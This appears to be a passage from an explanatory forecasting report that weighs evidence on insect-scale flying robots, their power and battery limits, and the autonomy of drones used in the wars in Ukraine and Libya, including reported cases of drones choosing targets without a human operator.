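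With the processor on board, the robot hovered for 10 seconds, then moved between two points 30 centimetres apart in a separate flight. Its top speed was about 20 centimetres a second, a tenth of what the lighter robot had reached with outside help. The room's cameras only recorded the flight. Moving the computing onto the robot hardly affected its accuracy, but the earlier switch from room cameras to onboard sensors had raised the hovering error by 65%. The processor used less than a quarter of one of its two cores.

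In *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers* (Zewe, 2026), Chen calls this "the first demonstration of an aerial microrobot that is sensory and compute autonomous". That description is fair for the short hovering flights, but not for the trip to the sunflower. Zewe's article does mention the outside power supply. *Robot volador posado en una flor* (Vazquez, 2026), a later short item in a Mexican science magazine, describes a robot with its own sensors and computer sitting on a flower, but doesn't mention the wire or the joystick.

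The team think the same processor could plan a route if the robot had a small camera and a few more range sensors, because the human operator only needed to make one or two decisions a second. A battery and its electronics would be harder to add, because they would weigh about as much as the whole robot does now. The research offices of the US Navy and Air Force helped pay for the work, although the team discuss pollination and search and rescue rather than weapons. Both offices fund a lot of basic science, so their funding is only weak evidence that anyone is planning a weapon.

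This robot is a real advance, because researchers had pursued onboard sensing at this scale for more than a decade. Someone who was watching in 2026 for an impressive insect robot, as a sign that killer drones were coming, should count this one only if their rule allowed a power wire.

### China's mosquito-sized device

A much smaller machine got far more attention in 2025. On June 20, the Chinese military television channel CCTV-7 showed a mosquito-like device from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). It is about 2 centimetres long and weighs 0.3 grams, according to *China unveils tiny spy drone that looks like a mosquito* (Min, 2025). A student, Liang Hexiang, held it between his fingers as he said that robots like it were suited to reconnaissance and special missions on the battlefield (DroneXL, 2025).

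The segment lasted about ten seconds and didn't demonstrate any of the device's other abilities, according to MrOrz, a contributor to the Taiwanese fact-checking site Cofacts. Someone had spliced unrelated footage of Harvard's RoboBees and an animated mosquito from a short film into a video that spread on social media. MrOrz could find no source for the video's claim that the device could paralyse enemy electronics.

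So the broadcast is evidence that the device exists, but not that it can fly a useful distance or send back a picture. Min reports that it carries many sensors and, citing a Korean newspaper, that its wings can beat 500 times a second. Neither claim includes a flight time, range or power source.

NUDT's research papers are a better guide to what it can do. *An insect-scale flapping-wing micro aerial vehicle inspired by tumblers* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that weighs 241 milligrams, close to the weight of the device on television. A light cylinder on top catches the air and rights the robot when it tips, like a toy that won't fall over. With no sensors or controller, the robot stayed stable for more than 15 seconds, though it drifted up to 10 centimetres sideways. After a light gust, it was hovering steadily again within 0.7 seconds. The design is a clever way to save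 weight, but it only keeps the robot upright and can't steer it.

In October 2026, a month before the sunflower robot, the same group reported a robot that flies without a wire, steadies itself and controls its height (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system...*). Controlling height is easier than steering, and "untethered" doesn't have to mean battery-powered, since Harvard's robot was also untethered when it flew under lamps. Even so, the paper makes it harder to argue that robots under a gram will stay on a wire for long. The Chinese group removed the wire and the American group removed the cameras, but a robot that needed neither and could also steer would be a much bigger step towards the drones in the scenario than either result alone.

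### Heavier craft that need less help

Before the sunflower robot, the smallest craft that could do all of its own sensing and computing was an 18-gram quadcopter called the Fünfliber-Drone, according to Hsiao and colleagues. It weighs fourteen times as much as their robot but, unlike theirs, carries a battery.

Much lighter aircraft have flown on batteries, steered by a person. In 2008 Delft University of Technology unveiled the DelFly Micro, which flapped its wings like a dragonfly, weighed 3 grams and carried a camera. It could fly for about three minutes at 5 metres a second, according to Scientific American's *Robot dragonfly takes flight*. Small toy quadcopters weigh about 7 grams and fly for about five minutes, Jafferis and colleagues note. These toys keep themselves level but drift, so a person has to steer them back.

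These older machines make the recent robots look less advanced in some ways. Eighteen years ago, Delft had a drone that weighed a few grams, carried a camera and flew without a wire, although it was 10 centimetres across and needed a pilot.

| Craft | Weight | What keeps it stable or on course | Power | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFly (2018) | 0.19 g | Nothing | Laser | Lifted off |
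| Four-winged RoboBee (2019) | 0.26 g | Careful balancing before take-off | Bright lamps | Flew briefly upwards |
| NUDT mosquito-sized device (2025) | 0.3 g | Not demonstrated | Not demonstrated | Appeared on television |
| MIT robot (2025) | 0.75 g | Room cameras and an outside computer | Wire | Hovered for 1,000 seconds, turned ten somersaults |
| NUDT untethered robot (2026) | Under 1 g | Stabilises itself and controls its height | No wire | Sustained flight |
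| MIT and Cornell robot (2026) | 1.29 g | Its own sensors and processor | Wire | Hovered for 10 seconds |
| DelFly Micro (2008) | 3 g | A person with a remote control | Battery | Flew for about 3 minutes |
| Toy quadcopter | 7 g | Levels itself, but a person steers | Battery | Flies for about 5 minutes |
| Fünfliber-Drone (2021) | 18 g | Its own sensors and processor | Battery | Flew autonomously |
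| AirPulse butterfly robot (2026) | 26 g | Its own sensors and processor | Battery | Climbed and turned |
| Black Hornet 3 | 33 g | Its own sensors, with a soldier directing it | Battery | In military service, flies for about 25 minutes |

Sunlight is another possible power source. In 2024 a team at Beihang University in Beijing reported sustained flight on natural sunlight with a craft weighing about 4 grams. It is light enough to count as insect-scale but, at roughly 20 centimetres across, too wide to pass for an insect.

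The butterfly robot, AirPulse, shows why it is hard to shrink a machine that already works. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control*, started with a prototype of about 50 grams and tried to make it 30% smaller in every dimension. Because weight scales with the cube of length, the new robot should have weighed 50 × 0.7³, or about 17 grams. It weighed 26 because the motors, battery and circuit board did not shrink in proportion to the wings. The team call this a scaling floor and say that getting below it will take new kinds of actuators and power sources. The robot's wingspan is 60 centimetres, nearly that of a pigeon.

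The smallest drones that armies use in numbers are not much lighter. The Black Hornet is a Norwegian helicopter that fits in a palm and carries ordinary and thermal cameras, so soldiers can look over a wall or around a corner. Several armed forces have it, including the American military, Min reports. The current version, the Black Hornet 4, is about 15 centimetres long, according to DroneXL, and weighs about 70 grams, twice as much as the model before it. But it flies for longer and copes with stronger wind. This tradeoff suggests that being tiny is not worth much to an army if the drone can't handle the weather. The drones used for most of the fighting in current wars are heavier still.

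None of these craft comes close to the full description in *AI 2027*. The DelFly Micro met the draft question's 5-gram weight limit but flew for only about a third of the required ten minutes. No robot in the table that meets the weight limit can recognise a person, or even see and avoid obstacles. The 18-gram quadcopter is more independent, but it would have to lose nearly three quarters of its weight to qualify.

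### Living insects with electronics

Some researchers skip the hardest engineering by starting with a live insect. A beetle or cockroach already has muscles, balance, eyes and a supply of energy, all in a few grams. The researchers fit it with a small pack of electronics and use electrical pulses to nudge it left or right.

Armed forces have been interested in insect cyborgs for at least twenty years. In 2006 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched a programme called Hybrid Insect Micro-Electro-Mechanical Systems to create them by placing tiny devices inside insects, as Min describes. In 2009 Hirotaka Sato, Michel Maharbiz and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported making a beetle take off, stop flying and turn by radio. They could bias which way the beetle turned, but it still did its own flying and they couldn't make it follow an exact path.

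More recent work has focused on insects that crawl. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, rescuers sent cockroaches carrying infrared cameras into the rubble. Hsiao and colleagues describe this as a success for small machines in disaster relief because the insects got through the debris and searched it, but they don't say that the insects found anyone. A German start-up, SWARM Biotactics, is developing cockroaches with camera packs for military reconnaissance and rescue.

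A cockroach is better than any robot in the table for searching a collapsed building, because it can walk for hours without a battery to power its legs. Insects are less promising as the basis for a swarm that flies to a chosen place, because they tire, slow down in the cold and sometimes ignore the steering signal, and factories can't mass-produce them.

Remote-controlled insects also complicate the forecast. A cockroach on the ground clearly isn't a flying robot, but a radio-controlled beetle might count as one, depending on who is judging. An army fielding such a beetle would only weakly support *AI 2027*, because evolution would have produced most of the design, which the scenario attributes to superintelligence.

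## Why can the smallest robots not yet fly on their own power?

One of the smallest robots can now fly on its own power, with limits. The untethered robot that China's NUDT reported in October 2026 runs on a lithium battery and stayed in the air for more than four minutes, according to Lu and colleagues. It weighs 984 milligrams, including a 350-milligram battery, and has a wingspan of 6.8 centimetres. Earlier robots weighing under a gram collapsed within about a second of flying without a wire.

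In the four-minute flight, the wings produced about a quarter more lift than the robot weighed, so it rose to the ceiling and stayed there until it landed. In a harder test, it measured its own height and hovered at 50 centimetres for over a minute. In another, it climbed more than 10 metres. But it can't steer. MIT's robots can, but they still get their power through a wire. Hovering takes surprisingly little power, so the limits are mostly in the parts that store and convert energy.

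### The minimum power for hovering

A hovering craft stays up by pushing air down. Suppose the air passes through the wings at speed v. In the ideal case it ends up moving at 2v below them. The mass of air moved each second is ρAv, where ρ is the density of the air and A is the area the wings sweep. Multiplying that by the final speed gives the upward force, 2ρAv², which has to equal the weight W. The power is the force times the speed at the wings, Wv. Eliminating v leaves

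P = W^1.5 / √(2ρA)

with P in watts, W in newtons, ρ about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre near sea level, and A in square metres. Engineers use the same formula for ordinary drones, with A as the combined area of the propellers, as in *Energy-Aware Dynamic 3D Placement of Multi-Drone Sensing Fleet*.

Doubling a craft's weight nearly triples the ideal power needed to hold it up, while doubling its wingspan without adding weight halves that power. Under this formula, smaller craft need less power per gram. If an engineer halves every dimension of a craft, its weight falls to an eighth and its ideal power to about an eleventh, so each gram takes roughly 30% less power to hold up.

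Real robots use far more power than the theoretical minimum. The four-winged robot that Harvard flew under lamps in 2019 weighed 259 milligrams and had a 3.5-centimetre wingspan, for which the formula gives a minimum of 2.7 milliwatts. Jafferis and colleagues found that its piezoelectric muscles drew 28 milliwatts, nearly all of which went into moving the wings. This is above the minimum partly because air resists small wings more strongly relative to the lift they produce. The electronics drew 110 to 120 milliwatts to supply those 28, so the robot used about forty times the minimum overall.

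### Parts that stop shrinking

An electric motor wastes energy mainly by heating its own windings. As the motor shrinks, its useful output falls faster than the heating does. Hawkes and Lentink (2016), in *Fruit fly scale robots can hover longer with flapping wings*, fitted a curve to measurements of real motors:

efficiency = L^1.7 / (L^1.7 + 0.001)

L is the robot's size in metres, defined as the side of a cube of water with the same mass. The curve gives 65% for a 16-gram robot, which weighs about as much as a large hummingbird. It gives about 28% at one gram, 12% at 160 milligrams, and less than 1% for a robot as light as a fruit fly, although that last figure extends the curve beyond the range of the motor data.

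Unlike motors, piezoelectric muscles stay around 30% efficient at any size. This is why Hawkes and Lentink's model favours motors and spinning wings for hummingbird-sized robots, but piezoelectric muscles and flapping wings for fruit-fly-sized ones.

Piezoelectric muscles need a couple of hundred volts, but a small lithium cell supplies about 3.7. In Hawkes and Lentink's data, the circuits that raise the voltage were about 70% efficient, and those that shape it into a signal for the wings were about 50% efficient. After further losses in the muscles and hinges, only about a tenth of the battery's energy reaches the wings.

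The converter is also heavy. Harvard's weighed 91 milligrams, slightly more than the robot it powered. Soft muscles like MIT's need even higher voltages. *Portable, High-Frequency, and High-Voltage Control Circuits for Untethered Miniature Robots* (Shao, Liu and Zhao, 2025) describes a compact control board for such muscles that handles up to 1,800 volts. A single-channel board weighs 2.5 grams, nearly twice as much as MIT's whole robot, not counting the separate part that generates the voltage. Shao, Liu and Zhao used the board in a 42-gram crawling robot.

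A smaller battery has proportionally less room for the material that stores energy, because its casing can't be made much thinner. A casing a tenth of a millimetre thick takes up 6% of the volume of a cube-shaped cell 10 millimetres wide, but 27% of one 2 millimetres wide.

Gu and colleagues ran into the same kind of problem, a "component-level scaling floor", with their butterfly robot. They observed it in one design and don't present it as a law, but the pattern is at least as strong in the lightest robots. The battery and circuit in NUDT's robot weigh 523 milligrams, more than half the total.

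### Enough energy for 80 seconds, but too little power

*Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot via Integrated Onboard Sensing* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) reports both the lift and the power use of the MIT robot that landed on a sunflower. Its four wing units can lift 600 milligrams each, or 2.4 grams together. For accurate control, the lift should be at least 1.3 times the weight, so the robot can weigh up to about 1.85 grams. It already weighs 1.29 grams, which leaves about 0.55 grams for a battery and voltage converter.

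The muscles draw 2.04 watts when the robot hovers at its current weight. Power rises with weight to the power of 1.5, so at 1.85 grams they would need

2.04 × (1.85 / 1.29)^1.5 ≈ 3.5 watts.

If the whole 0.55 grams went to a battery that stores 150 watt-hours per kilogram, a fair figure for a lithium cell, the battery would hold about 300 joules. That is enough for about 80 seconds of flight, counting the extra 0.12 watts for the sensors and processor.

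But the battery would also have to release its energy fast enough. Supplying 3.6 watts from 0.55 grams takes about 6,500 watts per kilogram, and published figures for real cells are much lower. *Analysis and Testing of a Flyable Micro Flapping-Wing Rotor* gives one such figure, from a 27.8-gram craft with rotating, flapping wings.

| Battery | Power per kilogram |
|---|---|
| What the MIT robot would need | 6,500 W |
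| Small commercial cell considered by Jafferis and colleagues, as rated | 1,200 W |
| Similar cells in other small robots | Over 3,000 W |
| 6-gram cell in the 27.8-gram craft | 2,300 W |
| NUDT's 0.35-gram cell, low-power flight | 1,100 W |
| The same cell, with height control on | 1,800 W |

At 3,000 watts per kilogram, a 0.55-gram cell delivers about 1.7 watts, less than half of what the robot needs to hover. The robot would never take off, even though the cell stores enough energy for 80 seconds of flight.

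This is still too optimistic, because it ignores the converter's weight and energy losses. NUDT's converter weighs 173 milligrams and is about 45% efficient. With those figures, the remaining battery would have to deliver about 8 watts, or more than 20,000 watts per kilogram, and would run out in less than half a minute. Even then, NUDT's converter couldn't power MIT's muscles, because its output is less than a tenth of what they would need.

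NUDT's flights show the same limit. The team's discharge tests suggest the battery lasts 280 seconds at 400 milliwatts. Height control raised the average draw to 634 milliwatts, which cut the estimate to about 125 seconds. Battery life fell by more than half when the draw rose by 60%, because a small cell delivers less of its energy when it drains fast. Lu and colleagues say heat and the battery's sustained discharge rate limit their flight time.

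A bigger robot could carry a battery, but that doesn't obviously solve the problem, because scaling up does little to reduce the power the battery must supply per kilogram. Hsiao and colleagues estimate that batteries and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams and require a robot 15–35% larger. If its lift and body weight both grow with volume, the finished robot would weigh about 3 to 4 grams, still under the 5-gram limit in the draft question. But it would draw roughly 6 to 9 watts. Even if the battery took up all of the added weight, it would have to supply about 6,000 watts per kilogram.

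NUDT's robot succeeded because its wings and muscles use much less power. At full lift, they support about 9 grams per watt, compared with 0.6 for MIT's robot when it hovers. All four of the NUDT robot's muscles share one electrical signal, which keeps the circuit light but prevents the robot from pushing harder on one side to turn or correct a tilt. MIT's robot controls each wing unit separately.

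No robot of about a gram has yet combined battery power with steering. Doing that will require better artificial muscles, a better converter or a better battery, and probably improvements in all three.

### Power from outside, and ways to use less

The simplest way to avoid a heavy battery is to leave the energy source on the ground. RoboFly's laser kept it in the air for less than a tenth of a second. A team at Toyota's research laboratory used radio waves. Their 1.8-gram robot took off with a receiver that supplied 4,900 watts per kilogram, according to *Habitat‐Specific Design Strategies for Untethered Soft Robots*, a 2026 review. That is more power per kilogram than any battery in the table supplies, but the flight lasted less than a second. Both methods also make the robot depend on a transmitter.

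Bright light has the same drawback. Harvard's robot flew for about half a second and rose 12 centimetres before it left the area under the lamps. Its solar panel weighed 60 milligrams and produced about 46 milliwatts in full sun, but take-off required at least 150 milliwatts. Jafferis and colleagues predicted that a version about a quarter larger would still need light one and a half times as bright as the sun to fly.

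CoulombFly, a 4-gram craft from Beihang University, can fly on natural sunlight. It lifts 30.7 grams per watt, about ten times as much as NUDT's complete robot. Its electrostatic motor is efficient, and its large rotor reduces the power it needs to hover. If the rotor is about as wide as the craft, some 20 centimetres, the hover formula gives an ideal power of only about 31 milliwatts. The craft uses roughly 140 milliwatts. This is the best evidence that a craft of a few grams can fly on very little power, but most of the saving comes from the large rotor, which an insect-sized machine can't have.

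Better muscles have brought steady gains. Harvard's switch from two wings to four raised efficiency by up to 29%. NUDT arranged its four muscles in a cross, so that their vibrations cancel out instead of shaking the body, and got 27.5% more lift than from two separate pairs. Converters have improved faster. Harvard's converter supplied 28 milliwatts in flight, while NUDT's can supply more than 310 and weighs less than twice as much. This comparison overstates NUDT's advantage a little, since 28 milliwatts may not have been the most Harvard's converter could supply.

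A robot can also save energy by perching. *Energy efficient perching and takeoff of a miniature rotorcraft* reports that drones under 100 grams often stay up for only a couple of minutes, which makes perching somewhere high an attractive way to keep watch. In 2016 Moritz Graule and colleagues at Harvard had a wired RoboBee cling to the underside of a leaf by static electricity, using about a thousandth of the power it needs to fly.

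A perched robot could also recharge, but slowly. A panel like Harvard's would need about 50 minutes of full sun to charge a battery like NUDT's completely, which would power four minutes of flight.

Engineers have also tried to build batteries into a machine's structure, so that the same material stores energy and carries loads. In 2024 a group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden reported a stiff carbon-fibre battery that stored about 30 watt-hours per kilogram, a fifth of the figure in the MIT example. The idea suits cars and airliners better than insect-sized robots, which have little rigid structure to replace because they consist mostly of muscles, hinges and wings that have to move.

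### What bees have that batteries lack

Insects show that no law of physics forbids a free-flying machine of this size. Honeybees forage kilometres from the hive, and monarch butterflies, which weigh about half a gram, cross much of North America. Both steer, cope with wind and find their way.

Insects' wings and muscles are not much better than the robots' either. Harvard's robot matched bees by producing 2 to 2.5 grams of lift per watt of input power, and its muscles produced more lift for their weight than a typical insect's, according to Jafferis and colleagues. NUDT's robot produces about 3 grams per watt. The comparison counts electricity for the robots and food energy for the bee, so it already includes the energy a bee's body loses as heat.

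The big difference between insects and robots of their size is the fuel. Sugar contains about 4,700 watt-hours per kilogram and fat about 10,500, some 30 and 70 times as much as a lithium cell, which holds about 150. This is partly because an insect takes oxygen from the air to burn its fuel, while a lithium cell has to carry everything its reaction needs. A milligram of sugar keeps a bee flying for about six minutes, while a milligram of battery would last 12 seconds at the same power.

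To fly for an hour at 400 milliwatts, NUDT's robot would need a battery that holds about 1,100 watt-hours per kilogram, more than ten times as much as its present cell and about twice as much as the best large lithium cells. Alternatively, it could keep its present battery and cut its power use to 37 milliwatts. It would then have to lift about 27 grams per watt, which CoulombFly has exceeded, but with a much larger rotor. The theoretical minimum for a robot of this weight and wingspan is about 10 milliwatts, so physics doesn't rule out the cut, but nobody has come close to achieving it at that size.

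Another option is to burn fuel, as insects do. In 2020 engineers at the University of Southern California built an 88-milligram crawling robot that runs on methanol, which has about as much energy as sugar. Its artificial muscles work by heating and cooling, which is far too slow to drive wings that beat a hundred times a second.

Insects show that a machine like this is possible, but they are weak evidence about when someone will build one. Robotic flies first left the ground in 2007, and none under a gram flew for minutes on a battery until 2026. Unless AI speeds up the work, a similar wait for the next step would last well past 2029.

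### Range, wind, navigation and radio

An obvious next project is to put MIT's sensors on NUDT's robot. The robot could carry the weight, since MIT's 244 milligrams of electronics would bring the total to about 1.23 grams and leave a lift-to-weight ratio of 1.5. The sensors would detect a tilt, but the wings couldn't correct it until the muscles received separate signals, which would require a more complicated and probably heavier circuit. Someone may well solve this before 2029, but the robot would still be far from useful, because it would fly around a room for only a minute or two.

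Range is the most obvious gap. A robot that flew at a metre a second for two minutes would cover 120 metres, with no charge left for the return trip. The draft question about the drones requires ten minutes of flight. To fly that long with height control on, NUDT's robot would need a battery that holds about 300 watt-hours per kilogram, roughly three times what its cell nominally holds. With a heavier battery, flight time would grow by a smaller proportion than capacity, because the wings would have to work harder to lift the extra weight.

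Wind is probably the hardest problem outdoors. A breeze that keeps leaves moving blows at about 4 metres a second. The fastest climb NUDT reports is 1.6 metres a second, with a wire supplying the power. A robot with that top speed would be blown backwards if it flew into the breeze. NUDT has photographed its robot taking off outside, but its flight measurements come from indoors. The light cylinder that keeps the robot upright also catches the wind.

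NUDT's robot has only one sensor for navigation, which measures height up to 2 metres. Near the end of one hover, the robot tilted slightly, overestimated its height and sank 25 centimetres. It also rotated slowly throughout the hover because it had nothing on board to stop it. MIT's robot is much better equipped, but its estimate of its orientation drifts by about 1.2 degrees a second and its estimate of its position by half a centimetre a second. If those rates held for the 80 seconds in the battery example, the errors would reach about 96 degrees and 40 centimetres. Larger drones correct such errors with cameras, maps or satellite signals, all of which require weight, power or computing that these robots can barely spare.

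Communication is limited as well. NUDT's operators control the robot by Bluetooth, and Lu and colleagues say the radio's range and the laboratory ceiling limited how high a climb they could measure. Sending pictures takes more equipment than sending a few commands. Shao and colleagues' crawler transmits live video through its own antenna, but it weighs more than forty times as much as NUDT's robot and doesn't have to fly. A tiny robot could operate with less radio contact if it made more decisions itself, but the extra sensors and computing would draw power from the same small battery.

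## How autonomous are the drones now used in war?

Large drones have the same trouble with radio as tiny ones, because armies jam each other's signals. A drone that loses contact with its pilot usually crashes or misses. Engineers in Russia and Ukraine have therefore moved some of the pilot's decisions to onboard software. In a few attacks since 2024, that software has probably chosen the target. In most attacks, a person still chooses the target and often steers the drone all the way to it.

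Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says drones now carry out 95% of battlefield strikes in the war there, according to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. Fedorov's ministry bought drones by the million, so he isn't a neutral witness, and his figure counts strikes rather than deaths. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 Russian targets in June 2026 and killed or wounded nearly 30,000 soldiers. Outsiders can't check either number, but the ratio of about one casualty for every seven hits is believable because many targets are vehicles, buildings and equipment. None of these figures separates drones steered by people from drones that steered themselves.

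### From remote control to swarms

"Autonomous" can describe several different abilities, and each takes over a different part of the pilot's job.

| Ability | What the drone does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Keeps itself level | Steers, finds a target and attacks |
| Navigation without satellite signals | Works out where it is and follows a route | Sets the route and chooses the target |
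| Terminal guidance | Steers over the last stretch | Finds and chooses the target |
| Target recognition | Picks out objects that look like vehicles or people | Decides which of them to attack |
| Target selection | Chooses a target and attacks it | Chooses the area and the kinds of target |
| Coordinated swarm | Divides the work with other drones | Sets the mission, and may approve each attack |

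A weapon can have one of these abilities without the ones above it, and some of these abilities are old. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, points out that American Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s. But a person chose beforehand where each missile would land.

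Under the Red Cross definition, whether a drone is an autonomous weapon depends only on whether it selects its own targets. Losing the radio link doesn't necessarily make it autonomous, because a person may already have chosen the target, just as a person aims an artillery shell that can't be called back. Military writers say a person is "in the loop" if they have to approve each attack, "on the loop" if they can watch and intervene, and "out of the loop" if they can do neither.

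### Navigation, and the alternative of a cable

Flying without satellite signals is now routine enough for supply runs. *Multi-drone control* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes for a group of drones so that they don't collide. The drones fly there without GPS, and the operator takes over each one only for the final minutes. One battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. The ministry wants to expand the system, so it had good reason to pick a favourable example, but the claim seems plausible because it is modest and the job is simple.

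Russia has drones and missiles that can do the same and keep heading for a target after losing contact with an operator, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN.

Armies can also avoid jamming without making their drones autonomous. Some drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these drones have grown from about a fifth to 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses. The cable limits range and can snag, but it leaves the pilot in full control. Soldiers would have little reason to put up with these drawbacks if software could already replace a pilot reliably.

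Other Ukrainian drones depend just as heavily on a link to a person. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on the satellite service Starshield disrupted crews that intercept Russian drones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) for that week. A September survey of the technology by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), concludes that AI helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course but can't yet fully replace the operator.

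### Terminal guidance

The radio link tends to fail in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone is low and hills or buildings block the signal. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it. Terminal guidance is the only kind of machine vision that either side had used at scale before 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

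Neither army publishes the share of its drones that have terminal guidance. Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-equipped drones in 2024, when its factories made roughly two million drones of all kinds, so the share was about half a percent. In 2025 the United States paid for another 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine. Kryzhanivska reports that Ukraine set aside about €30 billion for 9 million drones in 2026. Ten times the 2025 kit order would equip less than 4% of them. The true share could be higher because many manufacturers now offer some form of guidance, but it would have to be far higher to reach a majority.

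Hit rates are just as uncertain. The usual figures come from Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, who estimated in early 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, autonomous guidance cuts the number of drones a unit uses for each hit from about seven to fewer than one and a half.

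Nobody has published a proper test, which would send both kinds of drone against similar targets under the same jamming. Differences in targets and pilot skill could explain some of the gap. The National Guard's switch to cables also raises doubt. Software that multiplied hits by five at little cost should have spread through both armies by now.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first supposed case of a drone choosing its own human targets is from March 2020, when forces of Libya's UN-backed government were driving back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. A year later, *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) presented a long UN report on the conflict, and one paragraph in it made news around the world.

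The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down and "remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter of about 7 kilograms that flies into its target. The panel added that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross reprints the passage with commentary in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

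That is weak evidence for a killer robot. The "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom, and "remotely engaged" suggests an operator, if anything. The sentence about programming could describe what the Kargu-2 can do rather than what it did that day. The paragraph gives no death toll, and according to the AI Incident Database entry on the case, it isn't clear whether the attacks killed anyone. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) treated the claim as unconfirmed.

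The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the Kargu-2 can't choose and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. But STM had advertised the drone's autonomy before the controversy, so its denial is weak evidence. The drone was probably in Libya and may have attacked people. Whether it ever did so on its own is unknown and, after six years, will probably remain so.

### "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar

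A stronger claim became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that, in a test, soldiers had programmed quadcopters to fly to part of the front and then switch to a "Terminator mode", in which they would attack any target they found. The test involved ten drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. It took place around mid-2024 near the town of Chasiv Yar, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

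The drones sent back no video. According to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), drones with human pilots flew over afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. Chasiv Yar was one of the most heavily shelled places on the front, so something else could have killed the two men. The test also didn't involve Kokhanovskyy's present company, and a drone maker has an obvious interest in a story like this. His claim that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" goes well beyond the evidence from this test, which used ten drones and was followed by the discovery of two bodies.

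Still, this account is far more specific than the passage on Libya. It includes a named witness, a place, the number of drones and an unambiguous description of what the software was supposed to do. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls it, "if true", the most concrete confirmation yet of a machine killing a person by its own decision. It also notes that the test was a one-off. An army short of soldiers would probably have repeated the test if it had gone very well.

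### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

In the best-documented case, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators think software guided the drones for the entire flight.

Meduza lists their evidence. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Officials showed reporters two wrecks, each containing a small commercial computer of a type that costs a few hundred dollars. They said the computer from the fatal drone wasn't encrypted, so experts could see its target-recognition code and the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course. The experts believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where it was supposed to pick out something like a propane tank by itself.

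The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone hit a building before it reached the tanks. So the software doesn't seem to have chosen the three people the drone killed, or even to have hit the kind of object it was looking for. A person chose to attack a gas station in a city, and the software made a poor choice within that attack.

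All this evidence comes through Ukrainian officials, and the wreck of the fatal drone doesn't appear in the New York Times article. But reporters photographed similar wrecks, and a drone with no antenna is hard to explain unless it was autonomous. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop.

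Russia may have fielded an autonomous weapon even earlier. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that it "likely" has, in a drone called the V2U. Ukrainian specialists found no parts for operator control in captured V2Us, and the drones appeared to choose their own targets and coordinate in groups. CSIS adds that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties. If those casualties included deaths, they could conflict with the claim that Zaporizhzhia was the first fatal case. CSIS describes the result as "functional independence at the tactical edge", which is well short of the ability to run a mission from start to finish.

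Ukraine is testing similar systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Fedorov. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

### Kyiv in the autumn of 2026

Since late summer, Russia has attacked Kyiv almost daily with jet-powered drones, which are faster and harder to shoot down than its older long-range drones. They killed 13 people and injured more than 160 between September 22 and 28, according to Meduza's *Russia is wearing down Kyiv’s air defenses with near-daily drone attacks* (2026).

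More of these drones now look for their own targets. Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, summarises a Financial Times report from December 3 in which analysts and Ukrainian officials describe the change as a response to jamming. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on military technology, said that a jammed drone's standard program keeps it searching for a target until it runs out of fuel. Another program makes it strike wherever it is. Jamming used to protect cities by making drones miss, but it may only cause these drones to hit a different building.

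On the day of the report, a jet drone struck a shopping centre in Kyiv and killed at least four people. The article doesn't establish whether a person or a program chose the building.

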